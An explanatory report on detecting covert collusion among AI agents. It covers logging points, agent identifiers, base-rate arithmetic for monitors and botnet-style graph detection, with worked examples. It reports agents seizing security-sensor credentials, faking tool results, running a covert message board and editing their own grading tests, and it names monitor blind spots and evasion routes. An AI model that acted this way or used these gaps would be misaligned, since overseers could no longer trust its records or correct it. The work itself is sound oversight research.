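Many companies want more than flow records, so they decrypt their employees' web traffic with a device called a middlebox. The company first sets each computer to trust certificates that the middlebox issues. When an employee opens a website, the middlebox answers in the site's place with a certificate it has just made. It decrypts and inspects the traffic, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The employee's browser can no longer check the real site, so it depends on the middlebox to do so properly.

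*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how often HTTPS connections are intercepted. The web request names the browser, but in an intercepted connection the handshake comes from the middlebox's software. The researchers looked for such mismatches in nearly eight billion handshakes at three large services. They found interception in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites, and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies. Antivirus programs on users' own computers accounted for some of this.

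Interception often weakened the encryption. Of the intercepted connections, 97% at Firefox, 32% at the shopping sites and 54% at Cloudflare were less secure than the browser's own connection would have been. Among connections that passed through middleboxes, 58% had severe flaws that could let an attacker intercept them later. Durumeric and colleagues also tested 12 corporate middleboxes. With default settings, 11 of them exposed traffic to known attacks, and five introduced severe vulnerabilities, for example by failing to check certificates correctly. The tests took place in early 2016, and manufacturers have had time to fix those flaws, but one badly maintained device can still weaken every connection behind it.

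An operator can avoid the impersonation by configuring its agents to send messages and tool calls openly to a gateway, which forwards them. The gateway must still secure its outgoing connections, and it holds a lot of sensitive material in one place, possibly including passwords. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security sensors, so a gateway needs protection from the agents it monitors.

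A gateway can record the full text of a message and block it before it arrives. It misses whatever does not pass through it, such as a note in a directory that two agents share on the same machine. A company also cannot force another company's agents to use its gateway, because their operator decides where they connect. A marketplace or other platform can require every agent to go through its gateway, but only for business done on the platform. Encryption hides a message from third parties, such as a cloud provider or a regulator, who might want to compare many exchanges. The operators at either end can still read what their own agents send and receive.

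### Recording before encryption

The software that runs an agent assembles each request as readable text before passing it on for encryption. The operator controls this software, so it can save a copy of each request before encryption and each response after decryption. This requires no extra certificates or decryption and does not weaken the connection. An outsider cannot do this because the text is readable only on machines that belong to someone else.

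According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the company that deploys an agent can generally see all its outputs, including every tool call, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests sent to that tool. If the deployer rents its model from an AI company, the AI company can log the text going into and out of the model, along with the time, the session and the customer's account, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). It cannot see the agent's tools or what the agent does in the outside world.

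The July incident showed that an agent can fake a tool result, and that a log made by the agent's own software then records the fake. A second sensor in the operating system can help, because it records the programs that actually start. Sysmon, a logging tool for Windows, records each new program and network connection, and can also record address lookups together with the program that made them. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests raising an alert when a program looks up the address of a language-model service and then opens a command line. This rule is meant to find agents that employees run without permission. An operator with approved agents would need different rules, because its agents do this routinely, but it could use the same records to check whether a transcript is accurate.

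A sensor on an employee's computer also has blind spots. It cannot see inside virtual machines or containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate computers, and it misses agents that run entirely in the cloud. Operators often run agents in these places, so they need to build the sensor into each environment or into the system underneath it.

### Logs of shared services

A shared service, such as a document store or a package server, can log who read or wrote each item and when. If agents never message each other directly, this log may be the only record of both sides of an exchange. The agents' own logs show that one wrote a file and the other read one, but the service's log shows that it was the same file.

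The service's owner decides whether to keep such a log and how detailed to make it. OpenAI ran both the agents and the package service, so it could in principle examine both sides, while DSEwiki's owner could examine only one side. An operator cannot require an outside website to keep logs for it, but it can record its own agents' requests to that website.

An operator can rarely tell from a service log why an agent wrote something. The log may also fail to identify the agent, as happened when many of OpenAI's agents shared a credential. The log is at risk if agents take control of the service, as they did in July, so an operator should copy each entry to a separate system as soon as the service writes it.

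### Reasoning and activations

An agent's written reasoning can show why it acted, which other logs don't record. OpenAI's agents openly described their message board as covert, so a monitor reading their reasoning would not have had to infer this from file names and timing. But an agent may leave part of its plan out of its written reasoning, and a short task may not need any. If another company hosts the model, that company decides how much of the reasoning the operator receives.

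Activations are the numbers that a model calculates internally as it processes text. They exist whether or not the model writes down its reasoning, so they might reveal a plan that never appears in words. A monitor needs a separate tool to interpret them, and tools that use activations to detect collusion between agents are still experimental. Only the organisation that runs the model can record activations, so a company that rents its model from an AI provider normally cannot, even for its own agents.

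A monitor cannot use these two sensors on another company's agents. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes what a monitor can see when agents from several companies interact on shared infrastructure. It has their messages, tool calls and timing, often for only some of the agents, and it cannot examine another company's models or private instructions. Companies could agree to share reasoning logs after an incident, but these logs may contain customer data and trade secrets, so competitors seem unlikely to share them continuously.

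### Joining the records

To combine the records of two sensors, an investigator must work out which entries describe the same event. Suppose an agent's log shows an upload at 14:03, and a service's log shows a new file at 14:03 from an account called "build". The match is easy if only one agent uses that account. On OpenAI's second message board, however, agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under six days, an average of more than eight a minute. If the two systems' clocks differed by a minute, an investigator matching by time alone would have many candidates for each entry.

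Even if every sensor keeps a correct record, an investigator may be unable to connect the records without two kinds of identifier. An agent identifier names the agent that acted. An event identifier is a unique number that the software attaches to a request when it starts, and that every later system copies into its log. With both, the investigator can search for one number and find the agent's tool call, the gateway's copy of the message and the file it created.

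*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, because a name shared by a whole type of agent would not distinguish identical copies. It also recommends logging the full chain of actions and handoffs, which AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would require every log entry to state who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out and on whose authority. It warns that when one agent directs others and reports only a summary of their work, an entry such as "the agent decided X" no longer shows which agent made the decision.

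Identifiers are also of little use if agents can swap them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for credentials that expire, cover only specified actions and cannot be passed on by the agent. For the same reason, software outside the agent's control should attach the identifiers. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves, and a log that relied on such accounts would have listed users who did not exist.

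When an investigation spans two companies, the lack of a common identifier can delay it even if both have good records. Chocron and colleagues point out that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to find OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

Chocron and colleagues propose a workaround that needs no identifier in advance. An authorized investigator puts a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code, in text the unknown agent is about to read. The agent passes the text to its model, and the company hosting the model can search its logs from a narrow period for the string. A match identifies the customer's account. In tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to avoid detection. A second version, for operators who rewrite incoming text to remove such codes, hides the signal in features the agent needs for its task, such as the combination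 of a page's subject and layout. A moderator of DSEwiki could in principle have used the first version while the agents were still posting. The method depends on the hosting company's cooperation and does not work for agents whose operators run their own models.

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still left basic questions open, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether the identity should last beyond a single task. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and a follow-up demonstration project is planned, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that one aim of the project is to trace an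 action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who authorized the agent.

According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project will focus on agents inside a single organisation that already controls them and can see what they do. That would help with a case like the shared credential at OpenAI, but it would do less for Hugging Face or the owner of DSEwiki, who needed to identify someone else's agents. Chan and colleagues warn that measures for identifying and logging agents can threaten privacy and concentrate power. Both risks grow when the records cover many companies.

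## Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Even an operator with complete records has to find a few guilty cases among a very large number of innocent ones. If misconduct is rare enough, a monitor that looks accurate in tests will produce mostly false alarms. Intrusion detection researchers worked through the arithmetic around 2000, and it applies to monitoring agents with little change.

### Precision and the base rate

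Suppose a monitor examines N cases, of which a share b is misconduct. There are b × N guilty cases, and a monitor with recall R flags R × b × N of them. There are (1 − b) × N innocent cases, and a monitor with false-positive rate F flags F × (1 − b) × N of those. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

precision = (R × b) / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a probability, applied to alerts. The invented detector in the table near the start had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. At a base rate of 10%, 64% of its alerts were true. That share falls to 14% at a base rate of 1%, and to 1.6% at a base rate of one in a thousand. The AUROC is 0.875 in all three cases.

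When b is very small, 1 − b is almost 1, so half the alerts are true when F is about R × b. If misconduct becomes ten times rarer, the monitor needs a false-positive rate ten times lower to keep the same precision.

Tests of agent monitors tend to understate the share of alerts that would be false because their test sets contain so much misconduct. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agent behaviour, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then calculated how several detectors would perform if only 2% of runs were attacks. At that rate, one simple classifier with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%.

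*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes a similar correction for a detector of failed agent runs. The detector's precision was at least 97% on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed, but it would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. Some newer benchmarks, such as *PreAct-Bench* (2026), report precision at a stated base rate, which makes the results easier to interpret.

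A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers included. The classifier that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. An operator whose agents do a lot of authorised security testing should probably expect precision closer to 3.9%.

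### Axelsson's example

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. Its computers write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate of records with traces of an intrusion is therefore 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

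Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Every 100,000 records then produce two true alerts and one false one, so precision, the share of alerts that are true, is two thirds. If recall falls to 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that an IDS is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

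The example needs a limit on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson took 50% as a generous limit, citing studies in which operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants stopped trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on security staff.

Axelsson also compared published test results with a target of 70% recall at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The statistical anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in a large US military evaluation came close to the target, as did two methods that learned from programs' calls to the operating system. However, the military evaluation used simulated traffic, and its background traffic did not vary between training and testing, so its false-positive rates may have been lower than they would be on real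 traffic.

### A million agent conversations a day

Suppose an operator's agents hold a million conversations a day and 20 of them are collusive. Nobody has measured the real rate of collusion, so these numbers are illustrative, chosen to match Axelsson's base rate. Suppose also that the operator monitors the conversations with a classifier that reads the models' internal activations. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), such a classifier caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 24% at 0.1%.

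| False-positive rate | Recall | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 24% | 4.8 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 9 in a million | 45% (assumed) | 9 | 9 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a reviewer would open about 1,100 alerts for each true one. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. The table uses a recall of 45% even at that rate, which is generous, since recall had already fallen to 24% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

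A test of ordinary size cannot show that a monitor meets such a standard. Mohsin and Rahman had at most 3,894 harmless conversations, so a rate of 0.1% corresponded to about four false alarms. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n harmless conversations, the usual 95% upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 9 in a million would therefore require roughly 333,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

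A false alarm rate measured on one kind of work may also not hold on another. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold of a stronger version of their monitor to give 1% false alarms on committee discussions, but the same threshold gave 2.5% on code reviews. When they set the threshold on code reviews and tested it on committee discussions, the rate was 4.0%. At a million conversations a day, an increase from 1% to 2.5% would add 15,000 false alarms daily.

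Unlike the researchers, the operator has a very large supply of real, mostly innocent traffic. It could set the threshold so that only the 18 highest-scoring conversations each day raise an alert. This fixes the number of alerts without labelled examples, but it does not guarantee that nine of them will be true. That depends on whether collusive conversations score higher than the strangest innocent ones, and the operator would have to investigate alerts to find out.

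### Looking where misconduct is common

The same monitor's alerts are much more often true when a larger share of the population is guilty. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on OpenAI's second message board. If the tens of thousands of agents on that test numbered 30,000, the base rate was 4%. If the monitor had the same recall and false-positive rate for single agents as for conversations, it would flag 540 of the 1,200 participants and 288 of the other 28,800 agents, so about 65% of its alerts would be true.

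The base rate therefore depends on what the monitor examines. Over 90% of the entries in the directory that held the board were related to cheating, so even a detector that flagged every entry there would have had a precision above 90%.

An operator can raise precision by narrowing the population before running the monitor. Suppose a filter that takes little compute, such as one that selects long runs on tasks no model has solved, keeps 10,000 of the million conversations, including 16 of the 20 collusive ones. The monitor then raises 7.2 true alerts and about 100 false ones, for a precision of nearly 7% instead of 0.09%. However, it never sees the other four collusive conversations. The calculation assumes that innocent conversations that pass the filter are no more likely than others to trigger false alerts, which may well be wrong.

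### Combining several alerts

The filter and the monitor both provide evidence about the same conversation, and the odds form of Bayes' rule is convenient for combining it. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. An alert multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which here is 0.45 / 0.01 = 45.

Before any alert, the chance that a conversation is collusive is about 1 in 50,000. One alert raises it to about 1 in 1,100, a second to about 1 in 26, and a third to about 65%. Three alerts from a rather weak monitor are therefore enough to make collusion more likely than not, despite the low base rate, provided that the alerts are independent. Alerts are independent if, once we know whether a conversation is collusive, an alert on one check doesn't change the chance of an alert on the next.

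Waiting for three alerts in a row would miss most of the collusion, because only 9% of guilty conversations (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45) would set off all three. More checks would catch many of the missed conversations. A check that raises no alert is also evidence, and multiplies the odds of collusion by 0.55 / 0.99, or about 0.56. If the monitor checks each conversation ten times and raises four alerts, collusion is more likely than not. About 73% of guilty conversations would produce at least four alerts, compared with 2 in a million innocent ones. With four alerts as the threshold, the operator would get about 15 true alarms and 2 false ones a day.

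That result is too good to expect in practice, because alerts on the same agent or conversation are rarely independent. An innocent agent that triggers one false alarm usually has some lasting feature, such as an odd instruction or an unusual task, that will trigger more. Suppose that one innocent conversation in a thousand sets off the monitor at every check, perhaps because the agents are discussing a fraud case. These conversations would account for only a tenth of the monitor's false alarms, but about 1,000 of them a day would raise three alerts in a row, alongside 1.8 guilty ones. Precision after three alerts would fall from 65% to 0.2%.

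Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector and tested it on agents that had been told to collude and refused. It flagged 85% of these agents, compared with 88% of the agents that colluded. An alert therefore multiplies the odds that an agent colluded rather than refused by only 88/85, or about 1.04. Running the detector again on the same agent would mostly repeat the mistake.

A second alert is more likely to add evidence if it comes from a different sensor. If a service log shows that two agents on separate tasks wrote to the same file, and one agent wrote in its reasoning about hiding that file, an innocent explanation for the shared file may not explain the reasoning. Even then, an unusual but authorised joint project could trigger both alerts.

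### Deciding as soon as the evidence is sufficient

A monitor can decide how many checks to make as the evidence comes in. In sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the monitor updates a running score after each observation and stops once the score is high enough for an alert or low enough to clear the suspect. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applies this method to port scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses to find machines worth attacking.

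Their detector recorded only whether an outside computer's first connection to each new address succeeded. A legitimate visitor usually knows where it is going, while a scanner is guessing. Jung and colleagues assumed that a visitor's connections succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%. A failed connection is then four times as likely from a scanner, so it multiplies the score by 4, and a success divides it by 4. The score starts at 1. They wanted at least 99% recall and at most 1% false positives, and Wald's formulas turn those targets into two limits:

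- Raise an alert when the score reaches 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.
- Clear the computer when the score falls to 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.01.

Three failures in a row give a score of 64, which is too low to raise an alert. A fourth brings the score to 256 and triggers one. Four successes in a row clear the visitor. If the results are mixed, the detector continues monitoring.

Jung and colleagues tested the sequential detector on a day of recorded traffic from each of two research laboratories, both of which ran Bro. At the larger laboratory, excluding worms and some other known attacks, the detector found 96% of the scanners after an average of about four addresses. Bro's own rule waited for 20 addresses and found 15%. Snort, another widely used IDS, found 13%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the researchers had no independent list of scanners. They counted many computers as likely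 scanners because most of those computers' connections failed, which is also what the detector looks for. They acknowledged that this was nearly circular.

On the larger laboratory's full data, 99.8% of the sequential detector's alerts were true, which was possible because scanning was so common. Of the 16,914 computers that had tried at least four addresses, 14,103 were scanners, a base rate of 83%. The detector wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 innocent computers, or 1.2%. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would have made more than half of its alerts false.

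Sequential testing can allow for a low base rate by requiring more evidence. To reach even odds from 1 in 50,000, the score has to reach 50,000 instead of 99. Eight failures in a row would be enough, since each one multiplies the score by 4 and 4^8 is 65,536. If the observations are independent, the monitor needs only about twice as much evidence for a base rate thousands of times lower.

Jung and colleagues made the same assumption of independence. Of their 33 false alarms, 29 were web crawlers, which visit sites automatically, and proxies, which pass on requests from many users. Many of their connections fail for ordinary reasons, so after four failures a fifth is fairly likely. Waiting for eight failures would probably have cleared few of them. A scanner can also evade the rule by alternating bad addresses with good ones, which keeps the score from reaching either limit.

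An agent monitor could use a sequential test, scoring each new message or file access and stopping when it had enough evidence. It would have to learn from real traffic how much evidence a second or third alert on the same agent adds, and give repeated alerts of the same kind much less weight than simple multiplication implies.

### Searching for guilty pairs

Collusion involves at least two agents, so an operator may want to test pairs of agents for it. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 agents and almost 50 million among 10,000. If no pair is colluding and the test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 500 pairs with 1,000 agents and about 50,000 with 10,000.

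The test would need a false-positive rate of about 2 in a million to wrongly flag only one pair, on average, among 1,000 agents. Searching for groups of three would require a far lower rate, because 1,000 agents form about 166 million such groups.

False alarms also tend to come in clusters. An agent with an unusual writing style or schedule belongs to 999 pairs, and a test may wrongly flag hundreds of them. A reviewer who clears the agent can dismiss all those pairs together, so the total is less alarming than it looks. Because one unusual agent can set off so many alerts, many overlapping alerts are also weak evidence of a large conspiracy.

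An operator can reduce the number of tests by comparing only agents that have had recorded contact, such as opening the same file. If each of the 1,000 agents had contact with ten others, there would be 5,000 pairs to test and about five false alarms. But the operator would miss any pair that communicated only through unrecorded channels.

Another approach is to set one threshold for the whole search. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor scores every agent in a conversation and finds the group whose average score stands out most from the rest. They set the alert threshold based on the top group's scores in harmless conversations. The false-positive rate then applies to the conversation as a whole, however many possible groups it contains. The base-rate problem remains across conversations, since a 1% false-positive rate still produces about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

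### Choosing a threshold by its costs

An alert is worth investigating if the chance that it is true is greater than the cost of the investigation divided by the harm that catching a real case would prevent. If, hypothetically, an investigation costs $20 and catching a colluding group prevents $30,000 of harm, any alert with a better than 1 in 1,500 chance of being true is worth investigating. Precision far below 50% can therefore be acceptable.

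In the earlier example, the 0.1% setting is better than the 1% setting, although both prevent more harm than they cost. The 1% setting gives about 10,000 alerts a day, which cost $200,000 to investigate, and prevents $270,000 of harm. The 0.1% setting costs about $20,000 and prevents $144,000. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds 4.2 true alerts and 9,000 false ones, so each extra true alert costs about $43,000, more than the harm it prevents. The operator should keep lowering the threshold only while the additional alerts prevent more harm than they cost to investigate. If catching a group prevented $100,000 of harm, the 1% setting would be better.

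The calculation needs a base rate, which the operator usually does not know. With 2 collusive conversations a day instead of 20, even the 0.1% setting would lose money, because it would still cost $20,000 but prevent only $14,400 of harm. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, pointed out that a designer who knew how both normal and attack traffic behave could set thresholds optimally, but that designers lacked this knowledge, as they now do for agents.

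*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends the simpler rule of starting from the number of alerts a team can handle. A team that can investigate 200 alerts a day out of a million conversations needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,000. This rule doesn't require a base rate, and it takes into account that people who face thousands of false alarms stop reading them carefully. It doesn't establish that 200 is the right number, so an operator should still ask how much harm a missed group might do. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows it. An alert that automatically stops an agent's work may be far more disruptive than one that only takes up a reviewer's time.

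### Objections to Axelsson's argument

Axelsson's base rate depends on what counts as one case. The calculation treated every ten audit records as one event, and Axelsson conceded that this avoided the question of how much data a detector should examine before it decides. Suppose the site has 24 users, and one case is a user's activity over a day. If the two intrusions affect different users, the base rate is 2 in 24, or about 8%, so intrusions no longer seem rare.

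Changing the unit from single events to users does not by itself remove any false alarms. Each user generates about 4,170 events a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 event in 100,000 will wrongly flag a user on about 4% of days. Across the site, it still produces one false alarm a day along with two true ones. A larger unit helps only if the detector weighs the events in it together, for instance by checking whether a user's odd event at noon fits with the user's other activity that morning. The ability to combine evidence in this way is a good reason for agent monitors to judge whole runs or groups instead of single messages.

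The unit of analysis has a very large effect in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022). The paper applies a published detector's false positive rate of 0.37% to each packet on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. That gives about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If one analyst can handle 12 alerts an hour, the site would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

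The figure is so high partly because Erbacher treated each packet as a separate case. If the detector judged whole connections, and each had 50 packets, the same error rate would require about 740 analysts. That is still far too many, so Erbacher's main point holds. False-positive rates had fallen at most tenfold in about twenty years, while traffic had grown by much more. Erbacher also cites a survey in which 37% of security executives said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour, and 52% of those alerts were false. Sites evidently do not run detectors that behave like the one in the calculation. They may be choosing methods and thresholds that produce few enough alerts for people to read but miss more attacks.

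A monitor that misses most attacks can still be useful if its alerts are usually true. Suppose a monitor catches only 5% of collusive conversations but has a false-positive rate of one in a million. In the example of a million conversations a day, it raises on average one true alert and one false alert each day. A group that holds 30 collusive conversations has a 79% chance of triggering at least one alert, if the monitor's chance of catching each conversation is independent of the others.

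One true alert can also expose a whole group. A monitor that recognised only 1% of the agents on OpenAI's second message board would have flagged about 12 of the 1,200, and any one of them could have led a reviewer to the board. A strict threshold may therefore miss far fewer groups than its recall for single agents suggests. But misses, like false alarms, are not independent. If all the agents in a group use a method that the monitor does not recognise, it may miss them all, however many conversations they hold.

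## Finding groups from their pattern of contacts

One true alert exposes a whole group only if the operator can identify the flagged agent's partners. Often no member triggers an alert, because each one's conduct looks normal on its own. Mohsin and Rahman describe work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

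Network defenders faced this problem with botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers that take orders from one controller. Each computer may send only a little encrypted traffic in an ordinary format. But computers under common control tend to do the same things at the same time, and defenders can look for this pattern without reading any content.

### How botnet detectors find groups

*BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) grouped the computers on a network by the outside server they contacted. In each time window, it checked whether more than half of a group had started scanning or sending spam, or whether its members had sent the server similar messages. One match could be a coincidence, so a sequential test combined the evidence from several rounds. BotSniffer found all eight botnets in the test recordings. In 189 days of ordinary chat traffic, it wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers,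 and all 11 errors came from a fallback that judges a single computer rather than comparing a group. One test botnet contacted its server at random intervals, which defeated a check for regular timing but not the group comparison.

BotSniffer needs the members to share a server. Gu, Perdisci and colleagues (2008), in *BotMiner*, removed that requirement by comparing computers in two separate ways and then crossing the results:

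1. Record who talks to whom. The software merges a day's connections from one computer to one outside address and port into a single record. It describes the record by connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. Each of these becomes a distribution with 13 bins, so a record consists of 52 numbers.
2. Cluster by communication. An algorithm sorts the records into rough groups using only averages and variances, then splits each group more finely using all 52 numbers. Two computers can end up together even if they contacted different servers.
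3. Cluster by activity. An IDS logs scanning, spam, attempted break-ins and program downloads. Computers go into the same cluster if, for example, they scanned the same ports. The software discards clusters with only one member.
4. Cross the two. A computer's score rises with the overlap between its activity clusters and its communication clusters, measured as the members in both divided by the members in either. If ten computers scanned the same port, and eight of them share a communication pattern with two others, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Overlap between different kinds of activity also counts.

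Gu and colleagues ran BotMiner on ten days of traffic from Georgia Tech's computing college, which they presumed to be free of botnets. The IDS logged between 1,671 and 8,270 entries a day about suspicious activity. After BotMiner cross-checked this activity against the computers' patterns of contact, at most four false groups a day remained, and three days had none. In total, BotMiner wrongly flagged 37 computers out of about 7,900 (counting each computer once a day), a rate of 0.5%.

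They then added recorded traffic from eight botnets, one at a time, to one of those days. BotMiner found all eight, and 372 of their 374 members. But for most members, the test measured only whether the software could recognise a shared communication pattern. Three of the botnets supplied 354 of the members, and for those three the researchers assumed the activity cluster, partly because they had seen similar attacks in separate runs. The other five botnets had four computers each, and the researchers had set them up themselves. *CoCoSpot* provides better evidence for the communication half. It recognised over 88% of control connections from more than 20 botnets, mainly from the lengths of successive messages, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

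BotMiner's definition of a botnet leaves out groups whose members each receive different orders. This excluded few groups in 2008, because giving every machine its own job is a lot of work for a criminal. But AI agents routinely divide up work, so a colluding group may show no common activity, and the contacts between its members become more important for detecting it.

### Drawing the contacts as a graph

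GrIDS, an older system (Staniford-Chen, Cheung and colleagues, 1996), looked directly at contacts to catch worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It draws a graph with each machine as a point and each connection as an arrow. A worm produces a tree, because each infected machine can infect several others. The published sample rule joins pieces of activity that overlap and occur within 30 seconds of each other, and raises an alert when the graph reaches eight machines or 13 connections. The team ran a basic version on its own network for several weeks. They could tune it to catch a worm within seconds, with one or two false alarms a day, but thought it was too early to measure its accuracy.

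GrIDS can miss an attack that spreads slowly. This is a serious weakness for monitoring agents, because the first notes on OpenAI's message board went unread until the next day. A monitor would need a time window of several days to link such contacts, but a longer window also groups more unrelated activity together.

Another part of the design applies better to AI agents. Each department builds its own graph and passes a summary to the level above. In one example, three departments see two, five and three machines involved, too few to alarm any of them, but the level above can tell that the whole graph has ten. A group of agents spread across a company's teams could escape each team's notice in the same way.

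*INFA-Guard* (2026) draws a team of agents as a graph with an arrow for each channel through which one agent can message another. To catch covert coordination, the graph also needs shared files and services. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) counts two agents as having communicated if any path connects them, including through other agents or by observing what another agent did earlier. Four patterns in such a graph are worth a reviewer's attention:

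- New edges, meaning contact between agents that had none before or that work on separate tasks.
- Synchronised bursts, when many agents write to one place within minutes.
- Hubs, such as an agent whose files many others read before starting something new.
- Unusually similar actions by agents that are in contact.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* advises customers to record normal message rates and the errors between each pair of agents, and to alert on communication paths outside the documented design. It gives no figures on how well these measures work.

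### An example with twelve agents

Suppose that twelve agents work on separate coding tasks and share one file store. The store's log for half an hour might contain these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | All 12 agents read a style guide written by the operator |
| 14:03 | Agent 3 writes a file called tmp7 |
| 14:05–14:09 | Agents 6, 7 and 11 read tmp7 |
| 14:15–14:18 | Agents 6, 7 and 11 each write a file, and agent 3 reads all three |
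| 14:20–14:26 | Agents 3, 6, 7, 9 and 11 edit the tests that grade their own work |

The monitor should draw an arrow between two agents only when one reads what the other wrote. This rule gives six arrows, all new, with agent 3 as the hub. If the monitor instead linked any two agents that had opened the same file, the style guide alone would link all 66 pairs.

The four agents in contact all edited their tests, as did agent 9, which makes the overlap 4/5, or 0.8, by BotMiner's measure. Only five of the 495 ways to choose four agents from twelve fall entirely within the five that edited their tests, so if contact were unrelated to the editing, the chance of an overlap this complete would be about 1%. Agent 9 may have acted alone or used a channel that the log does not cover.

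A reviewer should look at this group, but the 1% figure is based on the assumption that every agent was equally likely to edit its tests. Suppose the tests for agents 3, 6, 7 and 11 were faulty, so that no honest solution could pass. Those four would then have reason to search the store for help and to edit the tests, and they might do both without agreeing on anything.

### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

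Botnet detectors work because ordinary computer users differ from one another. BotSniffer puts the chance that two unrelated users send similar messages at about 0.15. If members of a botnet respond alike 80% of the time, each similar response multiplies the odds of common control by 0.8/0.15, or about 5.3. Three in a row would raise a score from 1 to above 99, the alert limit in the earlier port-scan example. Copies of one model working on similar tasks are much more alike than human users are. If unrelated copies respond alike 70% of the time (an invented figure), each similar response multiplies the odds by only about 1.14, and passing the same limit takes 35 in a row.

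Shared instructions can make agents behave alike without any contact between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A detector of similar behaviour would have grouped these 133 agents, although none had seen another's work. Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

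Even traffic statistics can reflect a shared instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman trained a simple classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It separated colluding agents from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.883. When it had to separate colluding agents from agents that had received the same instruction but refused, its AUROC was 0.542, close to guessing.

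### Separating a common cause from communication

To tell the two apart, an operator needs a comparison group of agents with the same model, task and instructions but no contact. In the example, suppose the operator finds 20 other runs with faulty tests and no access to tmp7. If 18 of those agents edited their tests, there is a 66% chance that four independent agents would all do so, and contact isn't needed to explain the edits. If only two of the 20 did, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

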